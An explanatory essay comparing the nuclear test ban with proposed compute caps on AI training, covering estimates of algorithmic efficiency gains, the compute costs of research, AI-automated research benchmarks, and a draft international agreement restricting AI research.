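India declared a moratorium after its nuclear tests of May 1998. The government said one of them was a successful test of a thermonuclear device. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped prepare the tests, said the device had fallen well short of its intended yield. The government's nuclear scientists disagreed. A second test could have settled the dispute, but India has kept its moratorium. North Korea, the only country to have tested this century, increased its explosive yield from less than a kiloton in 2006 to well over 100 kilotons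 in 2017, over six tests.

A ban also prevents a government from using a test to announce itself as a nuclear power, as India did in 1974. A state could still claim to have the bomb, but its neighbours would have more reason to doubt that it worked.

The ban limits how far experienced states can depart from the designs they have tested. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2012 that even these states were unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of their past tests without several explosions of multiple kilotons. Monitoring networks and intelligence services would probably detect explosions of that size, even if the state tried to hide them. The American record fits the Academy's conclusion, since the W87-1, the W93 and even the Reliable Replacement Warhead all stay close to designs that the laboratories have tested in nuclear explosions.

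It is harder to say how much of the restraint the ban caused. The United States averaged about 22 tests a year for 47 years, and the Congressional Research Service says their main purpose was weapons development. But the country stopped producing new warheads in 1991, before the moratorium, as the Cold War was ending and demand had collapsed. Congress cancelled the Reliable Replacement Warhead through the budget, for reasons unrelated to physics. So for much of the past three decades, the United States was not trying very hard to do what the ban makes difficult. The programmes that began in 2025 may show more clearly how much the ban constrains weapons development.

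### Three verdicts on the ban

India and many disarmament groups argue that the ban failed to stop the advanced states from improving their weapons. India was one of three countries to vote against the treaty at the United Nations in September 1996, after India's broader draft had failed. The American record since then supports this argument. Armies value accuracy, a choice of yields and the ability to reach protected targets, and the United States has improved all of these without a nuclear explosion. Brown and Scheber, working inside the weapons laboratories, concluded that the treaty banned neither new weapons nor improvements to old ones. The treaty's preamble refers to ending the development of "advanced new types of nuclear weapons", yet the NNSA wants $27.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2027, part of it for weapons the agency describes as novel.

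Supporters of the treaty can answer that a ban on explosions could not stop anyone from attaching a better tail to a bomb. That would have required separate agreements limiting delivery systems or warhead production. They can add that none of the American weapons departs far from a tested design. India has come to accept part of this case. Prime Minister Vajpayee told the United Nations in 1998 that, with its moratorium, India had "already accepted the basic obligation of the CTBT", although India still has not signed. The Indian objection is right about weapons as a whole, but their nuclear explosives have changed less than it suggests.

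The Arms Control Association and many American scientists see that lack of change as the ban's main achievement, because they think it froze the most important part of the competition while the United States was ahead. The United States conducted about half of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests, so it already has the most data and benefits from a rule that stops every country from collecting more. Parney Albright, another former Livermore director, told Péczeli and Goodwin that rivals had invested less in stewardship and so had less confidence in their own weapons.

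A permanent American lead is a good reason for the Senate to ratify the treaty, but it is also what India and other non-aligned states objected to in Geneva. The lead may not last, because data from past tests become less useful as warheads change from the tested versions and the people who ran the tests retire, and China now has the world's fastest computer. The treaty also freezes only warhead design. China can still build hundreds more warheads of a type it has already tested, which may matter more for American security than a new design would.

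Some veterans of the weapons laboratories reject the ban because they think it binds only the countries that take it seriously and slowly destroys those countries' skills. Robert Barker, an assistant to Livermore's director, told the Senate in 1997 that stewardship "is not now, and never will be" a substitute for testing. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, supported stewardship but admitted that confidence in the stockpile had "decreased somewhat" since testing ended. More recently, Hopkins, one of the two Los Alamos veterans who want testing to resume, wrote that the knowledge needed to carry out a nuclear test was "all but gone".

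The argument about cheating depends on whether a test small enough to hide would be worth conducting. Russia ran many more hydronuclear tests than the United States during the Cold War and made them a larger part of weapons development. The National Academy of Sciences thought further tests could help Russia maintain its arsenal or change materials to improve safety, but doubted that they would produce new strategic capabilities. It also judged that Russia could develop new low-yield tactical weapons from past designs without any tests. China has no comparable experience with hydronuclear tests, so it is unclear what China would gain from them. The United States once used them to check one-point safety, which means that a detonation starting at one point in a weapon's high explosive would not produce a significant nuclear yield. Such a detonation is asymmetric, so predicting its effects takes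 a detailed three-dimensional simulation, which American computers can now run.

A hidden test of a kiloton or so would be more useful to an experienced state, which might muffle the explosion in a cavity. As a rough guide, Péczeli and Goodwin assume that this would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 70, so one kiloton would look like about 14 tonnes. The cavity would need a radius of about 50 metres, and the state would have to remove over 500,000 cubic metres of rock or salt without attracting attention. A cavity half as wide would reduce the signal only about tenfold. The state would also have to avoid its established test site, where seismologists can detect explosions of a few tonnes by comparing new signals with old ones. Russia or China could perhaps hide such a test. Péczeli and Goodwin conclude that the gain would not upset the strategic balance, though they acknowledge that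 the relevant intelligence is secret.

The argument about competence is stronger. The laboratories maintain some testing skills through subcritical experiments, but design skills need practice too. In 2019 the NNSA conceded that it was not fully exercising its ability to design, build and certify a new nuclear explosive. Work on the W87-1 and W93 warheads now provides that practice. This is awkward for supporters of the ban who also favour disarmament, because the best way to preserve competence without testing is to keep designing warheads.

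### The order to resume testing

All three verdicts became an issue in American politics again on 29 October 2025. Hours before meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping, Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War, his administration's name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said the process would begin immediately.

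The president's order was unclear. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. He then told *60 Minutes* that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were all testing and that the United States would test "like other countries do". Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in their podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Pentagon does not test nuclear weapons, whereas the Department of Energy tests them all the time in many ways.

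His officials gave different impressions. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as calling "resuming testing" a responsible step that would make nuclear conflict less likely. Two days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the planned tests would cover a weapon's other parts, with no nuclear explosion, and that people in Nevada need not expect a mushroom cloud. On 31 October, 174 states backed a United Nations resolution supporting the treaty and the moratorium, and the United States cast the only vote against it. American diplomats explained that their government was not seeking to ratify the treaty.

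Events since then have been closer to Wright's version. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) found that the April 2026 budget request had no line for nuclear testing, only more money for designing test assemblies that produce no nuclear reaction. Williams, who runs the agency that would have to conduct a test, had told senators at his 2025 confirmation hearing that he "would not advise" testing. Opponents in both houses of Congress introduced bills to block testing from resuming.

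A quick test would also teach the laboratories little. The Arms Control Association estimates that a simple demonstration explosion would take at least 18 months to prepare. A test with the instruments to produce useful data would take three years or more and cost several hundred million dollars. The head of the company that runs the Nevada site told Péczeli and Goodwin in 2020 that a very simple test might be possible in six months if the government waived the usual rules. Such a test might send a political signal, but it would not answer the questions about ageing or computer codes that make some scientists want to test.

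The experts whom Losey interviewed expected other countries to follow an American test and use the opportunity to catch up. Albright likewise thought that America's adversaries "stand by far the most to gain". Ten more tests would add 1 percent to the American total of 1,030 but 22 percent to China's 45. India and North Korea, which have tested even less, could use new tests to develop the lighter thermonuclear weapons that are hard to prove under the ban.

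Counting tests overstates the point somewhat. A modern American test would have far better instruments than those of 1992, and the laboratories could use the results to check codes that no other country has. Hopkins and Sharp favor testing for this reason. But the United States already certifies its warheads every year, and most of its weapons scientists think it can continue to do so, so better data would bring a modest improvement. A single successful test could matter much more to a country unsure whether its most advanced design works at all.

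The dispute with China has meanwhile moved towards detection and access to nuclear sites. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) connects the chemical explosion that the NNSA set off in Nevada in September 2026 with the muffled tests that Washington accuses China of conducting. A week later, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the two governments were discussing visits to each other's facilities, including the American national laboratories, an idea China had raised earlier in the year. Laboratory visits would not establish what happened at Lop Nor in June 2020, but they would give China more of the access it had expected in return for its openness in the 1990s.

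## Algorithmic progress under a fixed compute limit

Weapon designers cannot change the point at which a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, but AI developers can train a stronger model with the same number of operations by improving their algorithms and data. A fixed compute cap therefore allows more capable models each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce compute limits, calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to such limits.

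### Effective compute

Researchers describe the effect with a quantity called effective compute, the training compute that older, less efficient methods would have needed for the same result. If methods improve by a constant factor each year, then

*E* = *C* × *g*ᵗ

where *E* is effective compute, *C* the compute the developer actually uses, *g* the yearly gain in efficiency and *t* the number of years since the limit took effect.

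If *g* is 3, a run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP matches a run of 3 × 10²⁴ at the original efficiency after one year and 9 × 10²⁴ after two, close to the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A run of 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, matches a 10²⁴ run at the original efficiency once 3ᵗ reaches 100, which takes ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If *g* is 1.5, it takes about 11.4 years.

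A cap still slows progress a great deal. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With *g* at 3, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year without a cap and threefold with one, so after two years the uncapped developer has 25 times as much effective compute as the capped one.

The formula assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that compute and efficiency complement each other, so one can't simply extrapolate from gains in either alone over many orders of magnitude. Such an extrapolation is least reliable under a cap, which would fix compute while efficiency kept rising.

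### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

The standard early estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models, relating how well each one predicts text to its scale and date. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a yearly gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, which later work usually rounds to 3.

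Ho has since become less confident in that figure. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the same estimate a range of 1.5 to 64 after a recalculation with newer data. Ho also takes seriously the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the statistical model assumed all developers had equally good methods at any one time. If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, the effects of compute and methods are hard to separate in the data, and true progress could be as much as nine times slower.

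A later attempt, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), dealt with a different problem. Models soon reach top marks on any single test, so no test covers a long period. The researchers combined many tests into one capability score, *S*, and related it to training compute:

*S* = *a* ln *C* + *b*

Here *a* is how strongly the score rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They found *a* by comparing models of different sizes within a family that shared the same methods, then measured how fast *b* rose among the best models. With *a* at 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the yearly gain is a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

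That result is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, which give different estimates. Llama 2 implies a gain of 4 and Llama 3.1 a gain of 20. A low value of *a* means that compute explains less of the improvement, so the calculation attributes more of it to methods. The full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

Others choose a level of capability and track the smallest training run that reaches it. Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, used this method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and estimated that the yearly gain might be 60-fold. The method relies on very few models at each level. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that pair were representative, the fivefold monthly gain would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, in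 a year. Scher's overall guess is 20× per year, lower than the 60× estimate, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 200×.

Ho's best guess in 2026 is that algorithmic efficiency grows about 10-fold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Several other published estimates are near 3-fold or 4-fold, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they measure different things, which makes their agreement less meaningful. For example, the estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025) is based on the falling price of running finished models, which is a poor guide to how much compute a developer needs to train one.

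### How much of the gain depends on scale

Compounded over time, the 2024 estimate implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that total from the gains of individual inventions, but could not do so at small scale.

The experiments started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped its components for alternatives one at a time to measure how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the modern components saved less than a factor of 2. All the tested improvements together, including the Transformer itself, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for better data, better ways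 of splitting text into tokens, and designs that activate only part of the model for each token raise the total to about 76. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The researchers then trained models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to compare the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another. The Transformer's error fell faster as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

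The reason is in the slopes. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls as *A* × *C*^(−*α*) with the old method and as *B* × *C*^(−*β*) with the new one. The new method then matches an old run of size *C* with less compute, by a factor of

*f*(*C*) = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*).

The saving is the same at every scale if the slopes are equal, but it grows with compute if *β* is larger than *α*, even without any new invention. In a made-up case where *α*/*β* is three-quarters, a method that saves a factor of 30 against an old-style run of 10²⁶ FLOP saves about 9.5 against one of 10²⁴ and 3 against one of 10²².

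Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose effect depends on scale. In 2020 the standard advice was to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model, but in 2022 researchers found that the model and its dataset should grow at the same rate. The two approaches give similar results in small training runs and diverge in large ones.

When the results are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023 budgets, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the new balance between model size and data for a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, and together these multiply to a total gain of about 3,360. The first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale. The total corresponds to a factor of 2.1 per year, but at 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain over the whole decade may have been only about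 twentyfold, less than the improvement in hardware.

Part of *g* therefore reflects growth in compute. The compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, and each increase drew more benefit from existing inventions. Statistical estimates counted that benefit as yearly progress in methods. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger modern models, whose efficiency advantage grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Under a cap, the part of *g* that came from growing compute would disappear.

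The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the main result extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in either slope would change it a lot. The researchers also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might have performed better. Ho adds that capabilities kept improving in the year before February 2026 although training compute grew little, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain but better data probably can.

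Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested the role of data by training models with different combinations of recipes and datasets, using one published recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Each run used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Replacing the oldest dataset with the newest reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both improved compute efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued for a similar conclusion without such an experiment.

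Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. If so, data improvements help less as models grow, the opposite of the Transformer, and a capped developer would keep most of their benefit. But most of the datasets were selected from the same web crawl, and selecting more carefully from the same text can bring only limited gains.

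### Which improvements work in small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known inventions into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly in large runs. They tested five of these inventions in two small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Each run had 50,000 training steps, and they compared how many steps the changed and unchanged models needed to reach the same error. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

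| Change | Expected to depend on compute? | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which keeps signals in the network at a similar size | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode the order of tokens | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention, a faster way of using the chip's memory | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing data within the network | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
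| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some earlier ones | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |

As the researchers had predicted, the last two changes became less harmful as the model grew, but they ended up almost neutral rather than useful. The gains that were supposed to hold at every scale also shrank, from 3.5 to 1.8 for the combination, so the changes do not fit their labels neatly. The experiment tested only two model sizes, one about twice the other, which is too few to show where either trend leads. It does support the researchers' more modest conclusion that restricting hardware would not stop all progress.

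The two teams also disagree about designs that activate only part of the model for each token. Sanderson and colleagues did not test these designs but estimated their benefit at 7 to 11 times and expected it to appear mainly in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2.

Some improvements found in small models do carry over to larger ones. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looked at speedruns, contests to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Most of the progress in the contest for a medium-sized model came from scaling up changes that had already worked in the contest for a small one.

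FlashAttention shows why training time matters as well as FLOP. It barely changes the number of operations, but it cut training time for the larger of Sanderson and colleagues' models from 484 minutes to 320. A developer with a few unmonitored chips could use such a method to finish a run sooner, though the run would use no less of the legal compute allowance.

### What a capped developer could expect

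Estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier probably overstate what a developer under a cap could gain each year, because they include benefits that appeared only as compute budgets grew. A cap would also make some inventions harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues note that a scale-dependent method may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test, and a capped laboratory could not run the larger test that would show its value.

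Regulators can take only limited comfort from this. Gundlach and colleagues calculated their large gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, almost exactly the level below which the MIRI draft requires no report. A developer training at that level, let alone at 10²⁴ FLOP, would keep nearly all the benefit of the Transformer and of better-balanced training. It would lose only the further gains that known methods would bring in larger runs, and any new methods that work only at that larger scale.

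The most direct evidence near the proposed caps is Ho's single comparison of GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model used about the same training compute and did substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a yearly gain by a factor of 2 to 5 at constant compute. That may be too high, because developers now prepare their models for such tests, and because OpenAI had much larger models by 2025, which may have helped it make a better small one. Patel and Han's 1.57 may be too low for a cap of 10²⁴, because their runs were 100,000 times smaller. A planner might reasonably assume a factor between 1.5 and 5, but nobody has measured the gain in the conditions a cap would create.

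### Lowering the limit as methods improve

Regulators could respond by lowering the cap as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the cap would have to fall by the same factor to hold effective compute constant. That is a yearly cut of a third if *g* is 1.5, two-thirds if it is 3 and 90 percent if it is 10. The table applies the published estimates to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming that each gain holds at every scale.

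| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Years until 10²² FLOP matches the original 10²⁴ | Cap needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 10.2 | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | not stated | 6.2 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1–50 | 2.6 | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
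| Ho, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| Scher, overall guess, 2025 | 20 | 2–200 | 1.5 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

After only three years, the caps implied by the highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of 2,000. Governments would therefore need to monitor what models can do and adjust the cap as they learn more. The MIRI draft partly provides for this. Developers would have to hand over, on request, models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement's technical body could see how capable models trained with a given amount of compute had become. It would not have this information about models trained with less than 10²² FLOP.

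Under the draft, the head of that technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto. If the two governments disagreed about how fast methods were improving, a veto would let the cap loosen, with the permitted capability rising by a factor of *g* a year until they agreed.

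A falling cap would also affect more people. Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP partly because hobbyists would not cross it by accident. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, that reporting threshold would have to fall to 10²⁰ FLOP in 4.2 years to compensate. A single H100 can perform that much computation in about 28 hours, under the draft's assumptions about chip speed. The sixteen-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but someone would have to assess each kind of use, and there would be more of them to assess as the cap fell.

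Algorithmic progress would also make inspectors' work harder. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later if *g* is 3. According to the MIRI draft, 10,000 chips in one place would probably be easy to find, it is unclear whether 1,000 would be, and fewer than 100 would likely be quite difficult to find. Computing power per dollar also grows about 1.3-fold a year, so if *g* is 3, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall almost fourfold a year.

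The fixed compute thresholds in existing laws cover more developers as training budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, including 81 that would exceed 10²⁶. Regulators who want to concentrate on the leading models therefore have a reason to raise the threshold, while those worried about a fixed level of danger have a reason to lower it, because more developers can reach that level each year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold below the frontier the most cautious choice, but warns that it may burden developers unnecessarily.

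Scher and colleagues set their ban below the 2025 frontier so that better training methods would not immediately force a revision. This buffer would last ln(*D*/*C*) / ln *g* years, where *D* is the compute at which models trained with the original methods become dangerous, *C* is the cap, and *g* is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. If *D* were 10²⁶, a cap of 10²⁴ would last 4.2 years if efficiency tripled each year and two years if it grew tenfold. If *D* were 10²⁵, the cap would last half as long. Because nobody knows *D*, the length of the buffer is unknown.

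Progress may not be smooth enough for such a schedule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and Sanderson and colleagues put the figure at 20 to 50. If efficiency normally triples each year, one invention of that size would use up about two to three and a half years of margin, and regulators might learn of it only after someone had used it.

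Lowering the cap therefore works best if methods improve slowly, and becomes impractical if they improve fast. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects compute limits to become unworkable if one consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, agrees, and adds that the findings about scale help somewhat, because researchers need more chips to confirm that an idea works in large models, which makes their work easier to detect.

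## Small experiments that produce better methods

Researchers find better training methods by running experiments, which also use compute. A cap on the largest runs might therefore slow the search for better methods as well as the growth of models. How much it would slow that search depends on how large the experiments have to be.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure this. Barnett started with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had released them openly and described their training in detail. He then traced the pre-training methods in these models and their predecessors back to the papers that introduced them, and listed 36 innovations.

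For each one, Barnett added up the compute the original researchers used to train every model in their paper, including the stripped-down versions that show which part of a change matters. Barnett also recorded the speed of their hardware, because some methods need many chips for a short time. The experiments behind the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. At the chip speed the MIRI draft assumes, a single H100 could repeat them all in about 11 hours.

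Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. Eight of those nine are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check that the results stayed the same without training a whole model. They still needed enough chips for a brief trial. One 2021 method for spreading training across many machines ran on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. A limit on FLOP would not have stopped any of the nine, but a limit of eight H100s might have stopped five.

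The compute used for the other 27 grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Computing power per dollar grew much more slowly, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase, and the 27 also became steadily more expensive.

Barnett then calculated that about half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap set at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half under a cap set at the equivalent of eight H100s. Readers can use the full list to count how many would have fitted under the levels in the MIRI draft.

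| Cap on all the experiments in a paper (FLOP) | Innovations that fit, out of 36 | What the level corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 18 | Roughly the training compute of GPT-2 |
| 10²² | 24 | MIRI draft: reporting and approval |
| 10²³ | 29 | MIRI draft: ban on post-training |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | MIRI draft: ban on any training run |

All 36 fit under the draft's ban even when every experiment in a paper is counted together, although the ban applies to each run separately. The draft would still have restricted some of them because it allows only approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP, but that rule limits methods and would apply whatever the cap. A developer could also split one large run into several smaller ones, so a compute limit has to count related runs together.

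A cap near GPT-2's level would have affected recent work most. All eight innovations from 2024 used more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven used more than 6 × 10²². But researchers may have used that much only because they had it. Barnett expects people under a cap to run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and look for methods that suit small models. If past growth continues, the median compute-intensive innovation in 2028 will use about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will match about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research.

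The list leaves out unpublished methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google, which may have needed more compute, and post-training methods, which may have needed less. Hardware figures exist for only 23 of the innovations, and none of those 23 dates from 2024, so the eight-chip result probably overstates what a small cluster can do today. Barnett also counted only published experiments on methods that worked, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much compute went into methods that failed.

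### Ideas that stop working in larger models

Failed ideas could account for a large share of the compute needed to find better methods. In the 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, for the point that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Suppose one in five ideas that pass a small test also passes a test with a hundred times the compute. Researchers would need five large tests on average to find one good method, and those would use as much compute as 500 small tests. Barnett's estimates leave out much of this compute because only some of the papers include a large test, and other researchers often confirmed the methods later.

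Small tests can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. Multi-query attention saves memory, but it made learning less efficient in the small models of Sanderson and colleagues. Epoch AI explains that when it appeared in 2019, researchers tried it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its value was not obvious. It later became important in large models such as Google's PaLM.

The need to test methods at large scale is less of an obstacle for a developer who obeys a cap, because its methods only have to work at the cap. A developer training at 10²⁴ FLOP could test ideas at just under 10²², about a hundredth of the size, without telling anyone. The need for large tests is a bigger problem for a researcher with a small hidden cluster who wants to know what would work in a huge run. It would also hinder a government that planned to leave the agreement. Cochran and Paine feared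 that states would collect warhead designs under a test ban with a small exemption. A government could collect promising training methods in the same way, but it would not know which of those methods would work.

### AI systems that do the research

Barnett's figures describe human researchers, and an AI system that chooses experiments better could learn more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The AI under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, the same one every time, writes the code and runs it on a single H100. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the MIRI draft's assumed speed, about a seventieth of what the draft would let anyone use without a report.

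Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding AI and the same budget. They took the best human attempt at each task as the standard and calculated

*compute multiplier* = (chip time the expert needs) / (chip time the AI needs)

for reaching the same result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half the expert's chip time. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double.

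A cap on chips would do nothing to stop this kind of gain. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months for another year, it would grow sixteenfold, and 10²⁰ FLOP of experiments would achieve as much as 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP does with today's best models.

There are reasons to doubt this would happen. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate has not increased. Models now reach the expert's level much sooner, but how far they surpass it is improving more slowly. Each task also provided a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of that drop, and the human experts always had the score.

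Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts did not invent anything either. Most of them, and most of the better AI runs, combined known methods, which may be enough to make steady progress under a cap. An experiment on one chip cannot show whether an AI can tell which ideas will still work in a large model.

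METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied progress inside a leading AI company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

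That conclusion rests partly on a score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's own safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

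For a compute cap, the most important question is whether research slows when chips are scarce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers. In any case, Anthropic has far more compute than a capped developer would.

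Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, and Tadepalli calculates that counting those extra chips separately brings AI's share below half. The calculation uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt,

*progress* ∝ *L*^0.55 × *R*^0.45,

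where *L* is research labour, human and artificial, and *R* is the compute for research. With *R* fixed, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5 to double the pace. If a rule cut *R* to a tenth, progress would fall to about 35 percent of its former pace, and labour would have to grow 6.6-fold to restore it.

Tadepalli concludes that this favours regulating research compute. Thresholds for single runs do not limit research compute, since a laboratory can run any number of experiments below them. A limit on a developer's total compute or chips would come closer. Its effect is uncertain because the formula assumes that more labour can always make up for less compute. If some experiments have no substitute, a limit on research compute would slow progress more than the formula predicts.

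### Banning the research

The MIRI draft limits research directly. Besides gains in efficiency, Scher and colleagues worry about entirely different approaches to AI, such as brain-inspired systems, which might need so little compute that no cap would catch them. Their draft restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
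- methods for training advanced AI outside monitored facilities or evading the compute thresholds
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The agreement's technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research on their territory and could not fund, teach or publish it. Researchers could still work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models or robots for specific tasks, as long as the work did not advance general abilities.

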